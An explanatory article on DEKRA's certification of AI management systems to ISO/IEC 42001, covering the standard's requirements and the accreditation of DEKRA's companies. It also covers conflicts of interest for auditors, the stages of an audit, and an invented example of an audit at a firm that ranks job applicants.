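# DEKRA's certification of AI management systems to ISO/IEC 42001

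## What DEKRA offers and what ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, processes and records an organization uses to direct and control its development or use of artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote it jointly and published it on 18 December 2023 (IEC, 2023). DEKRA, a German testing, inspection and certification company, audits organizations against the standard and issues a certificate to those that pass. The certificate covers the way an organization runs its AI work and is not a test result for a model or product.

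DEKRA began in Berlin in 1925 as a motor vehicle inspection association, and its name is short for the German term. Vehicle services are still its main business, with around 34 million inspections a year (DEKRA, 2026). The group also inspects industrial plant, certifies products, and sells cybersecurity, functional safety and AI validation services under the label "Digital Trust". DEKRA had 48,155 employees in December 2025 and revenue of €4,441.7 million for that year. More than half of the revenue came from Germany, Switzerland and Austria, and under 4 percent (€166 million) came from the Americas.

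Accreditation applies to a company, not to the brand, so it matters which company within the DEKRA group issues a certificate. DEKRA Certification, Inc. sells the certification in the United States and, according to DEKRA's *ISO/IEC 42001*, operates independently of any consulting and training under the DEKRA name. Its sister companies are DEKRA Certification B.V. in the Netherlands and DEKRA Certification GmbH in Germany. The offer on the German certification site, DEKRA's *ISO 42001 Certification*, closely follows the wording of the group's page.

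### From standard to certificate

Standards organizations write the requirements in ISO/IEC 42001, and a certification body, such as DEKRA Certification, Inc., audits clients against them. A separate accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general requirements for bodies that audit and certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers those that certify AI management systems. According to *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, a listing by the standards retailer iTeh, certification bodies use the newer standard to run their audits, and accreditation bodies use it as criteria to assess certification bodies.

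Anyone who relies on an accredited certificate is trusting the auditor's judgement of the client and the accreditation body's judgement of the auditor, because the accreditation body does not repeat the client's audit. A certification body can also issue certificates without accreditation, but these lack the second check. DEKRA Certification, Inc. holds accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a US accreditation body.

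### Who can seek certification, and for what

The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 word for word, so its *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) contains the full international text. The European standards organizations have since done the same. iTeh's listing for the European edition, *Information technology*, records approval on 13 March 2026 "without any modification". Adoption as a European standard does not by itself give ISO/IEC 42001 legal effect under the EU AI Act.

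Any organization that provides or uses products or services containing AI can apply the standard, whatever its size or type. This includes companies that only buy AI tools. An organization can be a sole trader, a charity, a public authority or part of a larger body.

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Clause 4, on context, requires the organization to identify the internal and external issues that affect its AI work, including applicable law, and what customers, regulators and other interested parties require of it. The organization must also determine its role with respect to its AI systems, which may be provider, developer, user, partner that supplies data or integrates systems, or several of these. The role affects which requirements and controls apply and to what extent. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool will have far more to document about how its staff use it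 than about how the vendor trained it.

The client then sets the scope of its management system. It must take account of the issues and requirements it has just identified and put the scope in writing. The clause on scope doesn't require it to include every AI system it runs. An insurer could include the AI in its claims department and exclude the AI in its marketing department, and "top management" would then mean the people who run the claims department. This is a sensible way for a large company to start, but a customer learns little from the words "certified to ISO/IEC 42001" until it has seen the scope.

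### The management cycle

Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to set an AI policy that commits the organization to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving its AI management system. Top management must also provide the resources the system needs and give someone the responsibility and authority to keep it in line with the standard and report on its performance.

Most of the AI-specific requirements are in clause 6, on planning. The organization first sets AI risk criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks. The standard sets no threshold for this and doesn't list any risks that are always unacceptable. The organization then defines a risk assessment process. It identifies risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives, analyses their potential consequences for the organization, individuals and societies, estimates their likelihood where possible,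 and compares the results with its criteria to decide which risks to address first. Repeated assessments must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", so a team that scores the same risk differently each quarter, with no change in the facts, does not meet the requirement.

The organization then decides how to treat each risk and which controls it needs. A control is any measure that maintains or modifies a risk. The organization compares these controls with the reference list in Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any necessary ones, and writes a risk treatment plan. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. Clause 6 also requires the organization to set AI objectives, measurable if practicable, and to plan who will do what by when to achieve them.

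The remaining clauses will be familiar to anyone who has worked with ISO's other management standards. Clause 7, on support, covers resources, competence, awareness, communication and document control. Clause 8, on operation, requires the organization to carry out its plans, implement the controls, monitor whether they work, control relevant processes and products from outside suppliers, and repeat its risk assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes. Clause 9, on performance evaluation, requires monitoring, internal audits and a periodic review by top management. Clause 10, on improvement, covers nonconformities, which are failures to fulfil a requirement. The organization corrects each one, looks for the cause, checks whether the same problem exists elsewhere, and reviews whether the fix worked.

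Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* describes this as the Plan-Do-Check-Act method and contrasts it with "looking at the details of specific AI applications". The contrast is fair for clauses 4 to 10 as a whole, with one large exception.

### The AI system impact assessment

The exception is the AI system impact assessment, which must address particular systems and the people they affect. The organization must determine how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, in the technical and social setting where the system operates. It must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment. Where appropriate, it may share the result with interested parties it chooses, but the standard does not require publication.

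The two assessments overlap, but a risk assessment starts from the organization's objectives, while an impact assessment starts from the people the system affects, including those who never chose to deal with it. The guidance in Annex B lists matters to consider: a person's legal position and life opportunities, physical and psychological well-being, human rights, and effects on society such as misinformation, access to credit or the energy computing consumes. It names children, elderly people, people with impairments and workers as groups whose protection needs deserve attention. It also lists circumstances that can call for an assessment, such as a critical purpose, a high level of automation or sensitive data.

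Clause 8 calls for a new risk assessment when significant changes "are proposed or occur", but for a new impact assessment only at planned intervals or when such changes "are proposed to occur". Read literally, this means that unplanned drift in a system's behaviour would trigger a new risk assessment but not a new impact assessment. This may just be loose drafting, and a careful organization will apply the same triggers to both. But unplanned change is the main worry with systems that keep learning in use, and the standard's introduction mentions it.

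The organization largely decides how deep its impact assessment goes. ISO and IEC have a separate document on these assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*. Organizations can conform to ISO/IEC 42001, the older of the two, without using ISO/IEC 42005.

### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

Annex A contains 38 reference controls in nine groups. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the same count.

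| Group in Annex A | Controls | Example of what the group requires |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies related to AI | 3 | Document a policy for developing or using AI |
| A.3 Internal organization | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| A.4 Resources for AI systems | 5 | Document the data, tools, computing and people behind a system |
| A.5 Assessing impacts of AI systems | 4 | Assess and document potential effects on individuals and society |
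| A.6 AI system life cycle | 9 | Write a deployment plan and meet its requirements before release |
| A.7 Data for AI systems | 5 | Define how to record where data came from |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Keep use in line with the system's intended purpose |
| A.10 Third-party and customer relationships | 3 | Divide responsibilities among partners, suppliers and customers |

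Most of the controls require the organization to define, determine or document something. A few go further, such as those that require it to ensure that its data meet its own quality requirements and to keep event logs at least while a system is in use.

An organization does not have to apply all 38 controls in Annex A. It applies those it needs to treat its risks, adds its own if Annex A is not enough, and records the result in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and the reasons for including or excluding controls. For example, an organization may exclude a control because its risk assessment shows no need for it and no external rule requires it. It can justify an exclusion for all its AI systems or only for particular ones. Two certified companies in the same line of business may therefore use noticeably different sets of controls, and their Statements of Applicability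 will show the differences.

Annex B gives implementation guidance for each control, but the obligation to follow it is weaker. The organization has to consider the guidance, but it can modify it or substitute its own approach, and it does not have to explain in the Statement of Applicability which parts it has left out. For example, DEKRA (2025), the press release on the company's US accreditation, correctly lists human oversight among the subjects that the standard addresses, but none of the 38 controls has human oversight as its topic. Annex B includes it among the roles an organization might define and the matters its development process should consider. There is therefore no human oversight control that a client would have to explicitly exclude, although a client that builds AI for consequential decisions would struggle to justify a system without human oversight, given its own risk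 and impact assessments.

### One control up close

Control A.6.2.4 requires the organization to define and document measures for verifying and validating an AI system and to specify criteria for their use. The guidance mentions testing methods, the choice of test data and how well they represent the intended field of use, release criteria, and "acceptable error rates", but it gives no rates and leaves the organization to set them.

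Suppose two firms sell software that looks for tumours in chest X-rays. One firm releases a version once it misses no more than 2 percent of the tumours in a test set, and the other accepts up to 8 percent. Both can conform to A.6.2.4 if each has set its criterion, documented it and tested against it. Under the guidance, an organization whose system falls short should reconsider or manage the deficiency, and it may reconsider the performance requirement itself. The neighbouring control on deployment requires the organization to meet "appropriate requirements" before release, but the organization again determines which requirements are appropriate.

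An auditor can still ask the second firm where its 8 percent came from and whether it fits the firm's risk criteria, its impact assessment and the medical device law that its AI policy commits it to obey. If the firm's impact assessment describes a missed tumour as life-threatening, and its criteria class such harm as unacceptable, 8 percent will be hard to defend. The auditor would be relying on the firm's own documents and outside law, because ISO/IEC 42001 gives no figure.

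### DEKRA's account of the service

In its 2025 release, DEKRA invites organizations that develop, integrate or operate AI systems to apply. It lists readiness and gap assessments, a two-stage certification audit, later surveillance and recertification, and optional alignment with ISO/IEC 23894, which is guidance on managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 refers to ISO/IEC 23894 only in explanatory notes, so a client can pass the audit without following it. The guidance may still help a client with no risk method of its own, because ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes little about method.

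DEKRA also offers to combine the audit with those for ISO/IEC 27001 (information security), ISO/IEC 27701 (privacy), ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO 14001 (environmental management) to "minimize the audit effort", but it does not estimate the saving. The claim has a good basis, because ISO gives its management system standards a common structure, with identical clause numbers and titles and shared core text. A company that already holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate will have document control, internal audits and management reviews in place, and can extend them to AI. There is no such saving for the parts of ISO/IEC 42001 that have no counterpart in the other standards, chiefly the AI risk criteria, the impact assessment and the Annex A controls.

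DEKRA's pages differ somewhat on what the auditors examine. The service page, *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification for AI Management Systems*, is more exact and matches the standard. It says DEKRA's experts assess whether the management system meets the requirements, and whether the client has clearly defined and properly documented its risks, responsibilities and processes. A promotional page, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)*, goes further and describes an assessment of the client's "AI systems and governance structures" against international standards. Auditors will look at particular AI systems to see whether the client's processes work in practice. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no performance requirements for AI systems, so an audit against it can establish whether the client tested a system as planned, not whether the system is accurate or safe by any outside measure.

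## Which DEKRA companies are accredited, and by whom

Three DEKRA companies offer certification to ISO/IEC 42001. In the evidence available up to June 2026, only the American company, DEKRA Certification, Inc., had announced an accreditation for it. The Dutch company was still applying in April. The German company had not announced one, though the documents leave some doubt.

Each accreditation covers only the work listed in its scope. A 2022 policy of the Dutch Accreditation Council (RvA) does not allow a scope to name any legal entity other than the accredited one. Scopes can also be narrow. *Anlage zur Teil-Akkreditierungsurkunde D-ZM-16029-01-01* (2025), an annex to one of DEKRA's accreditation certificates from DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, divides the accreditation by standard, industry and office. DEKRA's Prague office, for example, may handle only one of the annex's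 three standards. So when DEKRA advertises "over 200 accreditations", a buyer still has to check whether any of them covers the standard in question.

### Company by company

In September 2025, DEKRA listed nine management system standards for which ANAB, the US accreditation body, had accredited DEKRA Certification, Inc. The list included ISO/IEC 27001 but not ISO/IEC 42001. On 4 November 2025, DEKRA announced that ANAB had also accredited DEKRA Certification, Inc. for ISO/IEC 42001. Readers can check ANAB's directory to confirm whether that accreditation is still in force.

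According to DEKRA's *ISO 42001*, DEKRA Certification B.V. in the Netherlands was still applying to the RvA for accreditation in April 2026 and would meanwhile conduct audits "in accordance with the certification scheme". It had probably not been accredited by early June. DEKRA's list of its Dutch accreditations on 8 June included ISO 27001 and ISO 27701 but not ISO/IEC 42001, and the Dutch-language version on 10 June didn't include it either. Company lists can be out of date, but buyers can check the company's current status in the RvA's public register, *Alle geaccrediteerden*. DEKRA's separate RvA accreditation for biometric AI is for product certification and doesn't cover ISO/IEC 42001.

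It is less clear whether DEKRA's German company, DEKRA Certification GmbH, is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. In May 2026 DEKRA was offering ISO/IEC 42001 certification on the company's website without naming an accreditation for it. DAkkS's *Anlage zur Akkreditierungsurkunde D-ZM-16029-01-00* (2022) lists nine partial accreditations for the company. The one with the Prague office covers quality, environmental and occupational safety management. DAkkS's *Anlage zur Teil-Akkreditierungsurkunde D-ZM-16029-01-07* (2023) covers energy management, and DAkkS's *Anlage zur Teil-Akkreditierungsurkunde D-ZM-16029-01-05* (2022) covers a single occupational safety scheme. Any of the other six, or a later extension, could include ISO/IEC 42001. But certification bodies tend to advertise new accreditations prominently, and the German company's website instead carried the announcement of the American company's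 accreditation, under a headline that began "DEKRA achieves accreditation". The text below identified DEKRA Certification, Inc., but a German reader who read only the headline would have thought it referred to the German company.

DEKRA's group brochure *Certification Services AI, Cyber and Information Security* could lead readers to make the same mistake. It is dated September 2025, two months before the ANAB announcement. It lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the services on offer and has clients apply to "one of our CBs (accredited certification bodies)". Those bodies did hold accreditations, but a body accredited for ISO 9001 can still issue an unaccredited certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. A client should ask which company will issue its certificate and whose accreditation mark will be on it.

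Other certifiers gained accreditation before DEKRA. The RvA's *Pilot for accreditation of certification of AI management systems under ISO 42001* (2024) began in August 2024 with three certification bodies. The British certifier BSI (2024) announced its RvA accreditation on 9 December, eleven months before DEKRA announced its accreditation from ANAB, and the Norwegian certifier DNV had announced one by February 2025. BSI (2025) added accreditation from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) in November 2025, and BSI (2026) added ANAB accreditation in March 2026, four months after DEKRA. DEKRA's German competitors have also obtained accreditation from foreign bodies. DQS (2026) announced an ANAB accreditation in February 2026, and TÜV NORD has two accreditations for the standard, one of them from UKAS.

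### What the accreditation body examines

Most of the requirements an accreditation body checks come from the general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The certification body must be a legal entity that can be held responsible for its certificates. It must identify and manage its conflicts of interest, use set criteria to decide who is competent for each task, keep records of its audits and decisions, and handle complaints and appeals. People who did not take part in an audit must make the decision on it.

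Assessors check this by reviewing client files at the certification body's offices and by watching its auditors at work with a real client, which is called witnessing. The RvA included witnessing in its pilot. Checks continue after accreditation, and the RvA (2025) runs them in a four-year cycle of surveillance and reassessment. Under an earlier RvA rule (2022), assessors visit every location in the scope at least once per cycle, and they may consider a location's possible ties to a consultancy when choosing which other sites to sample.

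All this applies equally to a certifier of environmental management, and an auditor who is good at reading waste records may know nothing about training data. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 therefore adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, which UKAS describes as supporting "a harmonised approach to technical competence". Auditors need to know how organizations build and use AI systems, what goes wrong with them, and what law applies. Someone on the team has to be able to tell whether an impact assessment has missed a group of affected people, or whether a developer's test data resemble the conditions of use. One person need not know everything, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires competence of the team as a whole and allows technical experts to support the auditors. The people who review applications and decide on certificates also need suitable knowledge.

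ISO/IEC 42006 adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, whose general impartiality rules still apply in full to AI certifiers. ANAB's requirements include both standards and its own Rule 59. The RvA accredited BSI before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so early accreditation is not evidence of stricter accreditation. Europe is now adopting ISO/IEC 42006, and the German standards institute published the draft European edition in July (DIN, 2026).

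### What an unaccredited certificate lacks

The audit behind an unaccredited certificate may be just as thorough. DEKRA Certification B.V. could well send the same auditors with the same checklists before and after the RvA's decision. But without accreditation, no one outside DEKRA has checked that those auditors understand AI, or that the company turns down applicants who ought to fail. The client and its customers also have no accreditation body to complain to if DEKRA handles a complaint badly.

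An unaccredited certificate also has practical drawbacks. It can't carry an accreditation mark or meet a tender that requires accredited certification, and it makes changing certifier harder. Under the transfer rules of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), long the world association of accreditation bodies in this field, a certification body may take over another's certificate without starting afresh only if a recognised accreditation covers that certificate. A company with an unaccredited certificate counts as a new client. Clients of the Dutch company therefore have reason to ask, before signing, what DEKRA will do with existing certificates once the RvA decides, and whether they would need a further audit.

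### How far ANAB's accreditation carries into Europe

EU Regulation 765/2008 requires national authorities to accept accreditations from other member states' national bodies as equivalent, and DAkkS (2025) refers to this duty on its certificates. The Dutch government tells businesses in *Accreditation inspection bodies and laboratories* that an accreditation from another EU country is valid in the Netherlands and that an RvA accreditation is valid elsewhere in the EU.

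ANAB is outside that system. Its accreditations are recognized in Europe through an agreement among accreditation bodies, who agree to treat one another's work as equivalent. According to TRECCERT, an ANAB-accredited certifier of individuals, a new organization called Global Accreditation Cooperation took over running this agreement from the IAF and its counterpart for laboratories in January 2026, and ANAB is a founding member and signatory. A European customer therefore has good reason to accept an ANAB-accredited certificate, but the EU regulation does not oblige a public authority to do so. The IAF's arrangement had sub-scopes for particular standards, so a careful buyer would check that ANAB's recognition covers ISO/IEC 42001.

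Recognition applies to certificates that DEKRA Certification, Inc. issues, but not to those that its Dutch or German sister companies issue in their own names. A company in Stuttgart that wants an accredited DEKRA certificate could contract with the American company, which could use a sister company's auditors for the audit visit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows a certification body to outsource audits under its own responsibility, but the certification body must make the certification decision itself.

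### Readiness assessments and the ban on consultancy

DEKRA offers readiness and gap assessments as well as certification audits. It may therefore be auditing work it helped to produce, depending on what the assessor does and which company employs the assessor.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 bans a certification body, every other part of the same legal entity, and any entity the certification body controls from providing consultancy. Consultancy means taking part in setting up, running or maintaining a client's management system, for example by writing procedures or giving the client specific solutions. These organizations may give generic information, explain what a requirement means, and provide training that avoids client-specific solutions.

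A readiness assessment need not be consultancy. An assessor may tell a client that its impact assessment doesn't consider foreseeable misuse, but it becomes consultancy if the assessor drafts the missing pages or tells the client which controls to adopt and how. In practice this limit is easy to cross, because a client who has paid for a list of gaps will naturally ask how to close them.

The outright ban does not cover assessments by a sister DEKRA consulting company that the certification body doesn't control. But ISO/IEC 17021-1 treats consultancy by a related body as a significant threat to impartiality, and the remedy it recognises is for the certification body to wait at least two years before certifying that client. A certification body also may not market its services as linked to a consultancy's. DEKRA's announcement doesn't identify the company that carries out the readiness assessments.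 If it is a consulting company, a single list of services from gap assessment to certificate is hard to reconcile with the marketing rule.

The US company says it is independent of DEKRA-brand consulting and training, and DEKRA's *ISO 27001 Certification* contains a German counterpart to that statement. This is the right commitment, but DEKRA's US page also promises to "align AI initiatives with organizational objectives" and to ensure "seamless integration" of the management system into existing frameworks. Taken literally, those promises describe consultancy. More likely, a marketing department wrote them without consulting the standard, and sales copy is not evidence of what auditors do. A client can settle the matter by asking which company is named on the readiness contract and requesting a sample report. If the report contains solutions, the client should expect either to wait the two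 years or to get the certificate elsewhere.

### When the client pays the auditor

A ban on consultancy doesn't remove a more basic conflict of interest, because the client chooses DEKRA as its certification body and pays it the audit fees set in their contract. DEKRA guarantees audits "free of conflicts of interest" and monitors threats from self-interest, self-review, familiarity and intimidation. ISO/IEC 17021-1 states more openly that income from clients is itself a potential threat to impartiality.

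The best evidence on how much this can matter comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Control plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

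Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. In response, the plants reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

The experiment shows that auditors whom clients choose and pay can produce reports that are close to worthless, and that this can be fixed, but it doesn't show that DEKRA's reports are close to worthless. Gujarat's plants faced a legal limit and penalties for exceeding it, so they had a lot to gain from a lenient auditor, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary. DEKRA also relies on its reputation in dozens of other markets, so it has more to lose from a scandal than a small local laboratory. The experiment changed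 several things at once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from no longer having clients pay their auditors.

Leniency is harder to catch in audits of AI management systems, though, because nobody can recheck a judgement that a risk assessment was adequate the way an engineer can remeasure a chimney. Accreditation provides a weaker check: assessors sample files and watch some audits, and the auditors know when they are being watched. It doesn't change who chooses and pays the auditor. ANAB also charges fees to the certification bodies it accredits, so the same conflict recurs one level up. EU law limits the conflict at that level by allowing each member state only one national accreditation body, which may not work for profit, whereas ANAB has competitors.

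## How an audit runs and what the certificate shows

DEKRA divides certification into seven steps: a review of the client's documents, an on-site audit in two stages, a report, a certificate valid for up to three years, two surveillance audits, and recertification. ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 fix most of this sequence for accredited certifiers. The Indian accreditation body NABCB includes the relevant clauses of both standards in the checklist it uses to assess certifiers, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

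### Before the audit

The client applies with its proposed scope, sites, staff numbers and outsourced processes, and names anyone who has advised it on the management system. It also supplies the system's documents, which DEKRA checks for completeness. DEKRA can decline the application at this point but must give reasons. The client must say whether it needs to withhold anything from the auditors, such as source code or raw data. If DEKRA can't audit the system adequately without that material, the audit can't take place until the client grants access.

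ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter than ISO/IEC 17021-1 about who may carry out the audit. It bans outsourcing, so DEKRA Certification, Inc. could not hand a Stuttgart client's audit to its German sister company. It could still contract individual auditors who work there, because that isn't outsourcing under ISO/IEC 17021-1.

Clients of the German company can also ask for a pre-audit. DEKRA (2023) describes this as a check of management documents with some random tests, and generally offers it once per customer and standard. For AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006 lets a certifier use a pre-audit to establish the scope and the client's readiness, but not to justify a shorter certification audit.

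### How long the audit takes

Audit time depends mainly on the number of people whose work affects the AI management system, so a 200-person company with ten people on AI work starts from the same figure as a ten-person AI start-up. NSAI, the Irish standards body, starts with the number of staff involved in the AI life cycle and then adjusts for the characteristics of the organization and its AI systems. The general factors in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include complexity, regulation, outsourcing, the number of sites and the results of earlier audits.

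Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* estimates audit time in auditor days, using figures it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. The figures are second-hand, so they are only a guide to a quotation. For up to ten people, the estimate is 5 days for an AI producer, which runs the whole life cycle from design to deployment, 3.5 days for a developer, provider or user, and 6.5 days for a client with several roles. For 126 to 175 people, the estimates are 13, 9 and 17.5 days respectively. Contractors and part-time staff count as full-time equivalents.

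On these figures, a producer with 170 people on AI work has 17 times the headcount of one with ten but gets only 2.6 times the audit time, so auditors see a smaller share of the work at a large client. The certifier must record how it justified the audit time. It can divide the days among team members but can't reduce the total, and it has to add time if it needs to evaluate corrective actions.

### Stage 1: is the system ready?

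In stage 1, auditors examine the design of the management system. The client supplies the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, including its AI policy, risk assessment and Statement of Applicability. According to DEKRA's *Audit FAQ*, they also look at the client's internal audits and management review. A client that has written all its policies but has not done an internal audit is therefore unlikely to be ready.

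After stage 1, the auditors write a report identifying anything they might classify as a nonconformity in stage 2. The client can fix these problems before stage 2, which serious gaps can postpone or cancel. At the German company, the interval between the two stages can't normally exceed six months. If the client is responsible for a longer delay, it pays for a new stage 1.

### Stage 2: does it work in practice?

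In stage 2, auditors check whether the client follows its own policies and whether the management system is effective. They interview staff, watch people work and examine records. An auditor might take a release from the client's log, ask for its test report, and then ask the engineer who approved it what would have happened if the test had failed. Auditors can do some of this remotely if the certifier has analysed the risks.

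Auditors can't examine everything, so they take samples. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to tell the client at the closing meeting that sampling introduces uncertainty, and the audit report must carry a similar disclaimer. If they find an immediate and significant risk, such as a danger to safety, they must report it to the client, and the certifier may change or end the audit.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have at least four years' work experience in information technology or data protection, including one year related to AI, and at least 24 hours of relevant training. One year is short for someone who may have to judge a statistical test for bias. The team can bring in a technical expert, but an auditor has to accompany the expert and remains responsible for the findings.

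The Dutch company adds what it calls People-Based Auditing. DEKRA's *People Based Auditing* lists six subjects: cooperation, commitment, exemplary behaviour, awareness of opportunities and risks, awareness of tasks and responsibilities, and knowledge of why the processes exist. For ISO/IEC 42001, DEKRA applies this to how people use AI systems and make decisions about them. The auditors give the client their findings at the end of the audit.

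It makes sense for an audit to look at how people behave, because a reviewer who approves every output without reading it defeats even a well-designed control. Some of this is ordinary auditing, since ISO/IEC 42001 already requires competence and awareness. But a nonconformity has to cite a specific requirement, and the standard doesn't require "exemplary behaviour", so a firm whose managers set a bad example could get uncomfortable feedback and still be certified.

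### Nonconformities and the certification decision

Auditors must support each nonconformity with evidence and discuss it with the client, but they may not suggest its cause or solution. They may also list opportunities for improvement, but they may not list a nonconformity as one.

DEKRA's Dutch company calls minor nonconformities "deficiencies" and major ones "serious deficiencies". In its *Method for handling deficiencies*, a minor one is an isolated lapse that is unlikely to make the management system fail. A major one means that the client does not meet a requirement at all, for example because the system has failed systematically or because the situation could lead to a breach of law or harm to health. These are the company's general audit rules and are not specific to AI.

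For a minor nonconformity, the client has 90 days from the audit to send an improvement plan, and DEKRA usually checks the result at the next audit. For a major one, the client has 30 days to send a plan and 90 days to remove the cause and prove it has done so. In an initial certification, ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certifier to conduct stage 2 again before recommending certification if it can't verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the last day of stage 2.

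The audit report then goes to people at DEKRA who did not take part in the audit. They can grant a certificate only after DEKRA has verified that every major nonconformity has been corrected and has accepted a plan for correcting any minor ones. A newly certified company may therefore still have known faults to fix. If DEKRA refuses certification, the client can appeal, and the people who handle the appeal must not have carried out the audit or made the decision.

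### Keeping, renewing and losing the certificate

The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision, and the second follows in the next calendar year. The client supplies its latest internal audits and management review, evidence that it has fixed earlier nonconformities, and details of complaints and changes. Each audit is shorter than the original certification audit, but DEKRA says the two surveillance audits together cover all aspects of the system. The report on each audit must give the current version of the Statement of Applicability and any significant changes.

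Keeping a certificate requires less than getting one. If the audit goes well, the certifier can rely on the lead auditor's conclusion without a separate decision. Someone outside the audit team must review any problems that could lead to suspension or withdrawal.

A developer may retrain a model many times between annual visits. The client must tell DEKRA promptly about major changes to its management system, but it is debatable whether retraining a model counts as one, so clients would benefit from agreeing on this with DEKRA at the start. DEKRA can also order an audit with little or no notice to investigate a complaint.

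DEKRA's Dutch company conducts the recertification audit at least four months before the certificate expires, although DEKRA's service page places recertification "three years after initial certification". Auditors reassess the whole system and its performance over the three years. The client must correct any major nonconformity before the expiry date, or the certificate lapses. DEKRA can restore it within six months if the client completes the outstanding work, but after that the client needs at least a new stage 2 audit.

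A certifier must suspend a certificate if the client persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses to allow audits at the required frequency. The Dutch company may also suspend a certificate for misuse or for repeated delays in corrective action, and the German company may do so for unpaid fees. A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid, usually for no more than six months. If the client doesn't resolve the problem in time, the certifier withdraws the certificate or removes the failing activities from its scope. After withdrawal, the client must stop advertising its certification.

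### An invented example

Suppose a 200-person Dutch firm sells software that ranks job applicants for employers. It applies to DEKRA's Dutch company with the scope "development, sale and support of applicant-ranking software at the Utrecht office". The scope leaves out the firm's newer chatbot, which interviews applicants. Forty full-time equivalents work on the ranking software, and the firm is an AI producer, so Sensiba's table gives 8.5 auditor days. DEKRA uses 2 days for stage 1 and 6.5 for stage 2.

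The auditors look closely at two controls. Under A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, the firm has decided to test every release for bias and to block any in which one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's. The auditors pick eight of the past year's 24 releases and compare the test reports with the release log. Seven are in order, but the eighth was an urgent patch released without a test. The engineer explains that a customer was waiting for it. This is an isolated lapse, so the auditors record a minor nonconformity.

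The second control, A.6.2.6, covers operation and monitoring. The firm's procedure requires a monthly check of selection rates at each customer. The auditors ask for the records of six customers and find none. They learn in interviews that the manager responsible left the previous summer and nobody took over the job. The failure affects every customer and could hide unlawful discrimination, so it is a major nonconformity.

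The firm appoints a new manager, checks all its customers in May and June, and adds the task to its handover procedure. It also changes its release software to block untested patches. DEKRA verifies the monitoring records before it decides on certification and leaves its check of the patch procedure until the first surveillance audit.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The firm and DEKRA sign the contract |
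| 1–2 March 2027 | Stage 1 |
| 19–22 April 2027 | Stage 2 |
| 22 May 2027 | Deadline for the plan to correct the major nonconformity |
| 21 July 2027 | Deadline for proof of that correction, and for the plan to correct the minor nonconformity |
| 6 September 2027 | DEKRA grants the certificate, valid until 5 September 2030 |
| 12 June 2028 | First surveillance audit starts |
| 11 June 2029 | Second surveillance audit starts |
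| 8 April 2030 | Recertification audit starts |
| 5 September 2030 | The certificate expires unless DEKRA has renewed it |

If DEKRA had been unable to verify the new monitoring by 22 October 2027, the firm would have had to repeat stage 2.

### What the certificate shows

The certificate would show an employer that the firm had a working system for managing its ranking software, as far as the auditors could establish from their samples. The auditors examined how the firm tests for bias but did not run the software on applicants of their own. DEKRA would not be certifying that the software is accurate, fair or safe.

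DEKRA's wording can make certification sound like approval of a product. Its 2025 press release quotes a vice president who calls certification "independent proof that an AI program meets rigorous, internationally recognized requirements", including for safety. "Program" here means an organization's governance programme, but a hurried buyer could take it to mean software. ISO/IEC 42006 is clearer, requiring the certificate itself to state that it doesn't authorize the labelling of products, processes or services. The conditions set by DEKRA's German company also forbid clients to advertise a product with the certificate or to suggest that DEKRA tested it.

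Named DEKRA clients with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are hard to find in public sources. The Dutch company keeps a database of its certified clients, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to confirm a certificate's status and scope on request, with limited exceptions. The certificate itself may give little detail. For example, DEKRA's *Certificate* for the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, which covers quality management under ISO 9001, describes the scope only as "Research and development projects in the field of cognitive systems". An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must also identify the version of the Statement of Applicability, so a customer knows which document to ask for.

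### The case for and against auditing the process

A test of the ranking software in April 2027 would reveal little about a version released in June. An audit covers the procedure for testing both versions, and auditors return each year to check whether the firm still follows it. One audit can also cover many systems. Bright Defense's *How Can Companies Prepare For ISO 42001 Audits?*, a vendor's guide, describes the standard as particularly useful for organizations with several systems and changing risks. Auditors can also find problems that a model test would miss, such as monitoring that nobody is doing.

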